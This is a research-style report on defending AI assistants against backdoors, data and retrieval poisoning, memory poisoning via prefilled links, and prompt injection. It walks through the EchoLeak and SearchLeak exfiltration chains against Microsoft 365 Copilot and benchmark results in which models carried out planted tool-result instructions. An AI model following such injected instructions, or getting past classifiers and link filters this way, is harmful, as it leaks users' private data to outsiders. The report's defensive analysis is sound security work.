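Some backdoors cannot be detected, but it may still be possible to defend against them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first checking for them.

They illustrate the idea with an unreliable program for addition and subtraction that gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, a user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for 7 + 20 and 5 − 20. The user then asks it to add the two results, and the random number cancels out, leaving 12. At least one of the three steps goes wrong about 39% of the time, so the majority answer over many repetitions, each with a new random number, is almost always right, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

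The same approach can protect a classifier if the true relationship between inputs and labels is simple enough that the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for several others. The paper proves this for relationships close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain logical functions, including shallow decision trees. The defender only has to query the model, and the guarantee holds however the attacker built it. But nobody knows a comparable formula for the correct category of a customer's email, let alone the correct reply.

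The 2022 paper proposed a simpler defence, averaging the model's answers to copies of each input with random noise added. This cancels the effect of small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can design a backdoor that requires a larger change. An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs similar to a chosen one, so averaging over them gives the same wrong answer. The method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* avoids this by querying inputs spread across the whole distribution.

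### Inspecting weights and activations

Someone who has the model's weights can look for a backdoor directly. This still monitors the model, but it uses much more information than accuracy or confidence checks do.

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced a scanner for open-weight models. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. TechRadar's *As adoption grows, confidence in safeguards must rise with it* describes some of the signs the scanner uses. A trigger phrase draws an unusual share of the model's attention and makes the output less random, and a backdoored model tends to reproduce memorised fragments of the poisoned examples.

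*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that produced a more variable behaviour, writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time.

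The scanner mainly looks for fixed triggers, and it assumes that a model will leak its trigger when it generates text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have activated it. It did stand out when the researchers compared the model's internal responses with those of a second model.

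Another approach examines the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The method failed on models that Khilar had trained to resist it, although their weights still contained traces of the trigger. Other methods require examples of comparable backdoored models. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites one such method, TRACE, which scored only 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

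An operator can monitor a model in use through its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes scored above 0.99 on the same scale at recognising when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, even when the examples used to build the probes did not contain the trigger. An operator could run such a probe on every request without first finding the trigger.

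*LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that almost perfectly separated triggered prompts from others in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The backdoor switched the output language, and the researchers knew the triggers in advance. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour, so disabling features that detect a trigger won't necessarily disable the backdoor.

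Most of these tests gave the defender advantages that a company would lack. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for testing under harder conditions. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean model for comparison and no certainty that the model is poisoned. If the pump company rents its model over the internet, it also has no weights or activations to inspect and must rely on the vendor.

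### What the data pipeline can record

Records of the training data can provide evidence missing from the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend storing the web address and collection time of each scraped document and, for machine-written text, the model that produced it. They also recommend logging every filter and transformation, and keeping hashes of the files. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one letter of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so a stored hash can later show whether the file has changed.

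Suppose the pump company fine-tunes its assistant on old correspondence, and somebody edits 60 of the letters between two training runs. Their new hashes will not match the old ones. Comparing the two dataset versions will show the changed sentences, and an access log may show whose account made the changes. But if a customer planted the same sentences in letters sent years earlier, every hash will match, because the company recorded the hashes when the letters were already poisoned.

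The table shows what each record would contribute in three situations.

| Record | Poisoned page, scraped as published | Data file altered after collection | Finished model replaced before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and collection time | Identifies where the page came from | Looks normal | Looks normal |
| Hashes of data files | Match | Differ | Match |
| Comparison of dataset versions | Lists the page as new, among many others | Shows the alteration | Shows nothing |
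| Filtering log | Shows that the filters accepted the page | May predate the alteration | Shows nothing |
| Hash of the approved model | Matches | Matches | Differs |

These records are useful only if an intruder cannot rewrite them. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend using storage where nobody can change a file once it is written, and requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset. They also suggest regularly checking that the hash of the model in use matches that of the approved version. Such checks are harder during training because the weights change at every step, and saving a complete record of each step would take an enormous amount of storage.

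Filtering out poisoned documents before training would be better than tracing them afterwards, but an attacker could get past even a good filter by planting more documents. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker needs to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. Those 250,000 documents would still make up less than a thousandth of one percent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens, the size Banerjee and Aarne use as an example. The example assumes that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model hundreds of times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained, which their experiments do not establish. A filter that wrongly discarded 1% of the clean text would also remove a trillion usable tokens.

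Some poisoned data is also hard to recognise. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack whose examples got past a language model acting as a judge, even though the judge had a full description of the attack. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls it impractical and prohibitively expensive for human experts to screen whole training sets. Developers can at least test their filters by planting known bad samples and checking that the filters remove them. If a filter suddenly fails this test, someone may have tampered with it.

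The records become more useful once investigators suspect something specific. If a scan or an incident reveals a trigger phrase, they can search the stored data for it, find the source of each match and see what else came from that source. This won't work if the phrase never appears in the data. Banerjee and Aarne cite a method that plants both the trigger and the behaviour without including either in the training examples, and they know of no technique for detecting it.

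### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The medical study instead checked the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of entities such as drugs and diseases and the established relationships between them. The researchers flagged statements that the graph did not support. This check does not depend on what caused a false statement, so it could also catch errors that did not come from poisoning.

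*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check found 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that detection rate with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. Harmful statements would probably be rarer in everyday use than in the test, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

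The check also depends on the graph being accurate, up to date and protected from tampering. It is better suited to medicine, which has large curated databases, than to most office work. The pump company could check delivery dates against its order system, but it has no reference database for most of what its assistant writes.

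## False documents and planted memories that the model repeats with confidence

An attacker can change an assistant's answers by adding a false document to the store that the assistant searches. This takes less effort than tampering with the training data and works as soon as a search returns the document. It also leaves the model's parameters as the vendor supplied them, so the scanners and hashes that might expose a doctored model would not detect the attack.

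### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is faithful if the documents in the context support it, and true if it matches the facts. Developers add retrieval so that the model relies on those documents over what it learned in training. If the supplier's latest email moves Ines's pump delivery from 12 May to 19 May, the assistant should give the new date. It would also give the date in a forged email, since it has no other information about where the pumps are.

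Models often follow misleading documents even on questions they can answer correctly without them. In an experiment from *When Context Misleads* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of a set of factual questions correctly with no documents. With misleading passages in the context, it answered 42.0% correctly, despite instructions to put the correct answer first and to be sceptical of potentially misleading passages.

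The model's confidence depends on the documents too. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, writes the probability of an answer *r* to a question *q* as a sum over the sets of documents *c* that the search might return:

$$p(r\mid q)=\sum_{c}p(r\mid q,c)\,p(c\mid q)$$

If the search returns the same set *c\** almost every time, this reduces to

$$p(r\mid q)\approx p(r\mid q,c^{*})$$

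If a model answers a question ten times using the same documents, the number of matching answers measures only how consistently the model interprets those documents. Any error in the documents is present in all ten runs.

Julka asked a system which pharaoh a certain Egyptian temple honours. The correct answer is Seti I, but the search retrieved the neighbouring temple of Ramesses II, and the system answered "Ramesses II" all five times. Across several sets of questions, all five runs agreed for 42% of the errors made by a system that searches a graph of linked facts, and for 59% of those made by an ordinary document search. Nobody had planted anything in these tests. Some of the errors may come from a model that is overconfident for other reasons, so Julka treats the figures as an upper limit on the share caused by retrieval.

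Planted documents can raise a model's confidence above its normal level. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, replaced two of the five documents in Llama-3.1-8B's context with planted ones. The model gave the word fragments in its answers a higher average probability than with clean documents, and ten runs of the same question produced more similar answers. An operator who sends the least confident answers for human review would therefore be less likely to send the poisoned ones.

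A model's confidence may stay about the same when the documents disagree. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. When one correct passage appeared with two that contradicted it, the two models in that test were about as confident as they were with the correct passage alone, but their calibration was much worse. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports very good calibration when some of the retrieved documents supported the right answer, and strong overconfidence when none did. A calibration test on a clean document store therefore gives little assurance about a poisoned one. There is no obvious replacement measure either. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) set out five conditions that a measure of uncertainty should meet once documents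 enter the context, and found that no existing method met all five.

Retrieval itself causes some of the errors. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 74 questions it could answer from memory. The model got 38% of them wrong after reading three passages from Wikipedia, and 57% wrong after reading three false ones. The wording of its wrong answers also became more assertive, by an average of 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 2. The sample was small, and Yigit-Sert rated the wording by hand.

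### Five planted texts among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how many planted texts an attacker needs in *PoisonedRAG*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) They took 100 questions from each of three public collections, picked a wrong answer for each question, and added five planted texts per question to a store of millions. In the main test, the attacker could not read the store, query the model or inspect the search program. The table gives the results for PaLM 2, a Google model.

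| Source of the questions | Texts in the store | Correct answers without the attack | Answers containing the planted answer | The same, if the operator rewords each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 79% |

Across all eight models in the test, the attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. The size of the store gave no protection because the application passes only the best few matches to the model, five in this test. On average, planted texts made up 89% to 100% of those matches, so the passages the model read almost all agreed with one another. The attack worked about as well on a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages. It succeeded less often, 52% to 72% of the time, against an agent that could search several times before answering.

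Rewording each question before the search, which might have stopped the planted texts from matching, lowered the attack's success rate by only 6 to 12 percentage points. A filter based on perplexity failed because the planted texts read like normal prose, and any threshold that caught most of them also flagged a large share of the clean texts. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, since the planted texts all differed. Passing 50 texts to the model instead of five helped the most, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Passing more texts also makes every request more expensive, and an attacker can respond by planting more.

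Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 questions that they had not targeted. The planted texts changed none of the answers in the main test, and 0.4% of them when the attacker knew the internals of the search program. A company that checked a random sample of its assistant's answers would therefore see about the same accuracy as before. The same is true of a backdoor with a rare trigger, but here the trigger is an ordinary question that any employee might ask.

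### Tests on newer models

Zou and colleagues counted any answer that contained the planted claim, even if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested how much this matters by repeating the attack on 100 HotpotQA questions with Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024. With five planted passages, 96 answers contained the planted answer. With one passage, 60 did, but a second model used as a judge classified only 35 of those as endorsing it and left nine undecided. Zou and colleagues had checked their own counts by hand and found little difference, perhaps because a context full of planted texts contains nothing that contradicts them.

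The choice of count also changes which defences appear to work. TrustRAG, a published method that filters passages and resolves conflicts between them, seemed useless against a single planted passage, because 60 answers still contained the planted answer. But by the judge's count, it cut endorsements from 35 to 11. Simply telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61.

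Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the retrieved passages. When one of the five retrieved passages was planted, the detector intercepted 59 of the 60 responses that contained the planted answer, but it intercepted none when all five were planted. A planted passage probably stands out only when there are ordinary passages to compare it with.

Ren and colleagues instead look inside the model, at its attention, the weights with which it draws on each part of the context. If document *k* receives a share *w* of the attention, the entropy of the distribution over *K* documents is

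$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\ln w_k$$

Planted documents tended to attract attention, which lowered the attention's entropy. Attention spread evenly over five documents has an entropy of 1.61, but if one document gets 80% and the others 5% each, the entropy is 0.78. A detector that combines entropy with similar measures scored between 0.83 and 0.93 on three collections (0.5 is chance).

Those collections consist of questions that require facts from several documents, so without an attack the model would normally spread its attention across them. Ines's question can be answered from a single email, so the model might concentrate its attention there even without an attack. The researchers planted only two of every five documents. If all five were planted, the model might spread its attention evenly among them. Like the methods for finding backdoors in activations, this one is unavailable to a company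 that rents its model over the internet.

The success of a single planted document depends heavily on the model. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared five one-document attacks, including a version of PoisonedRAG, on eight models. No attack was the strongest on all of them, and the attacks lost effectiveness at different rates from one group of models to another. Like Zou and colleagues, they counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained the planted one. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested a different attack, which needs the search to return two planted texts together. Its success rate ranged from 46.7% on GPT-5.3 to 93.3% on Llama 4. Combining keyword search with the usual search by meaning cut the rate at which the search returned both texts from 38% to zero. This is an easy and useful defence against attacks that need a pair of documents, but it does not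 address attacks that need only one.

### Memories that outlast the conversation

Many assistants keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferred writing style or the details of a project. The model retains nothing between requests, so the application saves the notes and copies them into the context of later requests, where they can affect the answers until somebody deletes them. Closing the original conversation or blocking the web page that a note came from doesn't remove the note. When an attacker plants such a note, security researchers call it memory poisoning.

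Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary companies were trying to plant memories in AI assistants as a form of advertising. Their web pages and emails offered a link to summarise an article with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for the summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries such as health, finance and legal services.

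The findings show that companies were trying to plant these notes. Microsoft did not report how often an assistant saved one, or how often a saved note changed a recommendation. It said that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The harms in its article, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on biased advice, are hypothetical. The count covers only links in email, so it does not show how many websites carry them.

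A planted document enters through retrieval, but these requests enter as the user's own message, so a log that records only the sender would attribute the note to the user. Suppose Ines clicks such a link on a seal manufacturer's blog in March. In May she asks the assistant which seals to order, and it recommends that manufacturer. Asking ten times would probably produce the same recommendation, because the application adds the note each time.

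A full trace of the May request would include the note, but the click that planted it happened in March. Microsoft published sample searches that security teams can use to look for such links in emails, chat messages and click records. The searches cover at most the previous 30 days, so by May they would no longer find her click.

Assistants condense earlier messages into summaries during long conversations, which can erase the information about who wrote each passage even when no note is saved. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) proved in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that no check of the text alone can distinguish a genuine record from a perfect imitation. The application must therefore record who wrote each passage when it arrives.

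### The dispute over the Pravda network

An outsider can try to influence an assistant that searches the web just by publishing. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, and called this "LLM grooming". The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots. The audit used 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to The Decoder, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

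Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues questioned both the figure and the explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In both Manchester and Bern, they gave 13 prompts to four separate instances each of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

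They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts and scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Dahal and Xiong later found that grouping answers that mention a claim with answers that endorse it distorts tests of planted documents in the same way.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes most of the 34 Pravda citations to data voids, topics on which reputable sources have published little. NewsGuard's narrowly worded prompts produced 14 of the citations, and the other 20 came from prompts the researchers wrote to match very specific stories on Pravda sites. Prompts about broad claims that major outlets had already debunked produced none. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all types of prompt.

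This reasoning counts against the idea that the network has changed chatbots' answers in general. It is weaker evidence about intent, since a propagandist who deliberately published on neglected topics would produce the same pattern of citations. Lawfare takes this middle position, that disinformation can exploit data voids, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that somebody may create a void artificially. They also call their audit preliminary. They ran it on one day, in English, and could not fully rule out that the chatbots had made up some of the false claims themselves. In a quick retest of two NewsGuard prompts, described in a University of Technology Sydney article (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot both called the claims false, but the article's author considers the test anecdotal.

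Pravda articles may also influence models through their training data. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) has looked for the network's material in sources that developers may use. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia and in notes that X users add to posts. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies training text for many models. By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year before. One monthly release contains roughly two billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in a single release, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

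DFRLab could not test whether any model had absorbed these pages, because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cutoff of December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. DFRLab gave the model the first sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, so a model does not necessarily absorb the pages that Common Crawl archives.

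DFRLab still predicts that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models, citing the finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. That finding offers limited support because the backdoor responded to an artificial phrase that presumably appeared rarely in the rest of the training text, whereas a false story about the war in Ukraine competes with everything else published on the subject. The prediction is more plausible for neglected topics and for languages with less training text.

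### Records of documents, answers and memories

Suppose someone adds a false schedule to the pump company's document store, and the assistant tells Ines that her order will arrive on 2 June. The pumps arrive on 12 May, and nobody is there to unload them. If the application stored the IDs of the documents behind each answer, an investigator could trace Ines's answer to the schedule. The index should show who wrote the schedule, which account added it and when. The investigator could then list every other answer that used the schedule and every other document from the same account.

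The table compares these records with the usual measurements. It assumes that the attack affects few of the assistant's answers.

| Measurement or record | False document in the company's store | Note planted through a link | Propaganda in web search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all answers | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Confidence | Unchanged or higher | Probably unchanged | Probably unchanged |
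| Drift in users' questions | None | Little or none | None |
| Author and entry date of each document | Shows the account and the date | Shows nothing | Shows the site, and when the assistant fetched the page |
| Documents used in each answer | Identifies the affected answers | Shows nothing, unless it includes saved notes | Identifies the affected answers |
| Time and source of each saved note | Shows nothing | Shows the link and the date | Shows nothing |

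The record of a saved note must give a more specific source than "user". It should show whether Ines typed the request or a link filled it in, and in which conversation the assistant saved the note. Ines can then delete the note, and the company can search for other employees who clicked the same link.

A record of sources does not show which documents are false. Julka tested a rule that accepts an answer only if repeated answers agree, the retrieved passages support it and the search found relevant links in its graph of facts. The rule accepted only 7.7% of answers. Of those, 91.9% were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. The rule is also designed for retrieval errors. It checks whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved passages, so a false answer would pass this check if a planted passage stated it.

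Dahal and Xiong's method is more useful once an investigator suspects a particular document. They keep matched records of the answers to each question with and without the planted passages. They also remove those passages from the context and rerun the question to see whether the planted answer disappears. An investigator who suspects the delivery schedule could do the same with Ines's question. Removing one document may change nothing if the attacker planted five, so the author and entry date would help identify which ones to remove together.

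The company does not control a web page's author account or publication date, but it can record the address and time of retrieval and keep a copy of the text in case the page changes. If a Pravda site appears in these records, the company can exclude it from future searches. It cannot exclude an article that the vendor's model was trained on, and its records would not show that the article had influenced an answer.

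## Emails and links that made Microsoft 365 Copilot expose private data

A false document in a company's store can lead an assistant to a wrong answer. A document that contains an instruction can also make the assistant send the user's files to an outsider, even when its answer is right. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, demonstrated this in January 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. Copilot can draw on any email or file its user can read. An outsider could obtain confidential text from an employee's files by sending that employee one email. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

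### EchoLeak, one boundary at a time

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) uses Aim Labs' report to reconstruct the attack. The data crossed four trust boundaries, and a safeguard failed at each.

The first boundary was between outside email and Copilot. The attacker had no account at the company and could not query Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email. Microsoft had placed a classifier here, a program trained to recognise text that tries to give an AI instructions. It missed this email, which was worded like an ordinary business request to a human. A mail log would have recorded the sender and date, and a log of the classifier's decisions would have recorded that it passed the email. Neither entry would have stood out at the time, but an investigator could have used them later to find other recipients.

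The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question that made it seem relevant, such as one about the status of a project. The search then placed the email in the context together with internal files, which Copilot's permissions allowed because the employee was entitled to read all of them. Reddy and Gujral class this as a failure of least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs, because nothing stopped a stranger's text from directing what happened to the confidential files. A list of the documents in the context, with the origin of each, would have shown the outside email next to the files. This alone is weak evidence, because employees who correspond with customers and suppliers would routinely produce the same combination.

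The third boundary was where the answer left the model. As the email instructed, the model included a web address in its answer with some of the confidential text written into it. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from answers, but it did not detect this one. A copy of the unfiltered answer would have been the clearest evidence of the attack, since a normal answer would rarely include an unfamiliar address containing part of an internal file.

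The private text could leak only when something opened the address, and the employee's software did this automatically when it loaded the images in an answer. The last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the services that a page may contact. The attacker's server was not on the list, but the list did include a Microsoft service that would fetch material from other addresses on request. The employee's software contacted that service, which then contacted the attacker's server and delivered the text. The company's network log would have shown a connection to Microsoft. Only the Microsoft service's log, which Microsoft would normally hold, would have recorded where the request went next.

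The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee could not have known from the answer that it had influenced Copilot. An assistant's own list of sources therefore cannot replace a list made by the search program, which the email's instruction could not alter. Linking the four records in one trace would make the evidence much stronger, because an outside email, a confidential file and an unfamiliar web address containing text from that file rarely appear together for an innocent reason.

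Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from an AI product in real use. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These attacks all depend on a system that combines private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Researchers quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* said EchoLeak was new because the victim did not have to click anything. The victim did still have to use Copilot, but only in the normal way.

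Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and completed them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports the stronger claim that attackers did not access user data. Microsoft's lack of evidence supports that claim only if the company had kept and searched records that would reveal such an attack. Customers used the vulnerable service for at least four months without knowing about the flaw, and any warning would have had to come from their own monitoring.

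### A useful answer while data leaves

The usual measurements of the model would not have given that warning. The answer could be correct, as in the example of the forwarded purchase contract, because the employee asked about a project and could receive a fluent, accurate summary of it. At most, she would have noticed an image that failed to load. Repeated answers would still agree about the project, so confidence would probably have stayed the same. A drift monitor would have counted one more business email among thousands.

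The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, shows how widely a model's results for completing tasks and for resisting attacks can differ. It describes two sets of simulated office tasks, MirrorDojo and MirrorDyn. In each attacked run, a user gives the model an honest task, and one of the tool results contains a planted instruction, such as to forward a security code to an outside address. The graders recorded separately whether the model completed the user's task and whether it followed the planted instruction.

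On MirrorDyn, a model called Inkling 1T carried out the planted instruction in 45.4% of runs. It still completed 75.0% of the users' tasks, compared with 76.7% without an attack, a difference of one task in 60. On MirrorDojo, the attacks lowered Inkling's completion rate more, from 83.5% to 51.2%. But every run behind the lower figure contained an attack. If attacks were as rare as the triggered requests in the backdoor example, even a drop this large would be too small to notice in the overall completion rate.

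Counting refusals wouldn't help either. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, used a language model as a judge and found that 19.6% of attacks compromised the assistant. None of the assistants refused more than 1% of the time. A model can resist an injection by continuing the user's task, so a low refusal rate is compatible with both good and poor security and can't be used to detect attacks.

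### What changed in SearchLeak

A year after EchoLeak, another chain of flaws let outsiders take data from Copilot's search tool for businesses. Varonis Threat Labs found it and named it SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft site. The link opened Copilot with a request already filled in. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. The victim's browser then contacted an approved Microsoft service, which passed the data on.

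| Boundary | EchoLeak, disclosed June 2025 | SearchLeak, disclosed June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Into the context | An outside email got past the injection classifier | A link filled in the user's own request, and link filters trusted its Microsoft address |
| Access to private data | The user's permissions covered the files | The user's permissions covered the mailbox, calendar and files |
| Out of the model | The filter did not recognise the outside address | The safeguard acted on the finished answer, after the browser had begun loading it |
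| Out to the internet | An approved Microsoft service contacted the attacker's server | A different approved Microsoft service did the same |
| Action by the user | Ordinary use of Copilot | One click |

The data left in essentially the same way in both cases. The answer contained an address, the user's software opened it automatically, and a trusted service carried the data past the list of approved services that should have stopped it. Repairing one route had not removed the general problem that an approved service may contact unapproved ones.

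SearchLeak's instruction arrived by a new route, in the place reserved for the user's own words. A record of where the context came from would show a stranger's email in EchoLeak but not in SearchLeak. A rule against obeying retrieved documents would not apply to SearchLeak, and a log that gave the source only as "user" would be misleading, as with planted memories.

The output safeguard made the answer harmless only after the browser had sent the data, so anyone who later examined the finished answer could find nothing wrong with it. The Next Web points out that a mailbox may contain one-time login codes and password-reset links that stay valid for several minutes, so an alert the next morning would come too late to protect them.

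Varonis advises companies to watch for Copilot links that contain encoded material and for unusual requests to the approved service, and to limit the documents that Copilot can search. Limiting the documents is probably the most dependable of these measures, because it also reduces the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers and again said it had no evidence of malicious use.

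SearchLeak also resembled Reprompt, an earlier one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot that Varonis reported in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed in January 2026. The technique then worked on the business version despite its additional safeguards.

Less is public about CVE-2026-24299, a flaw that Microsoft disclosed between those two. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record published on 19 March, states that an outsider could use a form of command injection to obtain information over the network. The attack was hard to carry out and required some action by the user. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation in its assessment two days later. Microsoft's record places the flaw in the same general category as SearchLeak but does not describe the steps of the attack, so the two may have had little else in common.

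### Why the severity scores differ

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. SearchLeak scored 6.5 and CVE-2026-24299 scored 5.3, although all three could expose the same kinds of data.

Much of the difference comes from how easily an attacker can succeed. Consider a flaw that an outsider can use over the network without an account, and that exposes data without altering it or affecting other components. For such a flaw, the scoring formula reduces to

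$$\text{score}=3.60+5.94\,a\,u$$

rounded up to one decimal place. Here *a* is 0.77 if the attack is straightforward and 0.44 if it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The value of *u* is 0.85 if the victim need not do anything and 0.62 otherwise.

| Flaw | Attack | Action by the victim | Calculation | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-26164 | Straightforward | None | 3.60 + 3.89 | 7.5 |
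| SearchLeak | Straightforward | One click | 3.60 + 2.84 | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Difficult | Some | 3.60 + 1.62 | 5.3 |

The first row covers another Copilot flaw, which Microsoft recorded in *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), published in May. Its score of 7.5 is the highest this version of the formula allows for a flaw that only exposes data, so EchoLeak's 9.3 must reflect more than exposed data and an easy attack.

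Microsoft's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026), from January, describes a Copilot flaw that also scored 9.3, even though the attack required some action by the victim. The assessors judged that the flaw affected other components and that an attacker could alter data as well as read it. But the written description mentions only information disclosure, as do the descriptions of the lower-scoring flaws. This suggests that part of the gap between 6.5 and 9.3 depends on how an assessor defines the affected component and counts the consequences.

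Microsoft also rated SearchLeak "critical" on its own severity scale, which doesn't have to match the numerical score. Neither rating reflects how much a particular employee can read. A company that lets Copilot search everything has more to lose from a flaw rated 6.5 than a company with tight permissions does from one rated 9.3.

### Training models to ignore injected instructions

Those who would rather improve the model than monitor everything around it have a good reply. EchoLeak worked only because the model followed an instruction in an email. If developers can train models to ignore such instructions, the private data never reaches the answer, and the weaknesses in the filters and approved services matter much less.

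Developers have made considerable progress against prompt injection. Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (its published account of the model's tests) that, in tests of safety during independent work, the model improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting these attacks, with gains in coding, browsing and operating a computer. Reflection AI's November results for other companies' models include some very low attack success rates. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded without a defence and with a short standing instruction to treat tool results as data.

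| Model | MirrorDojo, no defence | MirrorDojo, with instruction | MirrorDyn, no defence | MirrorDyn, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
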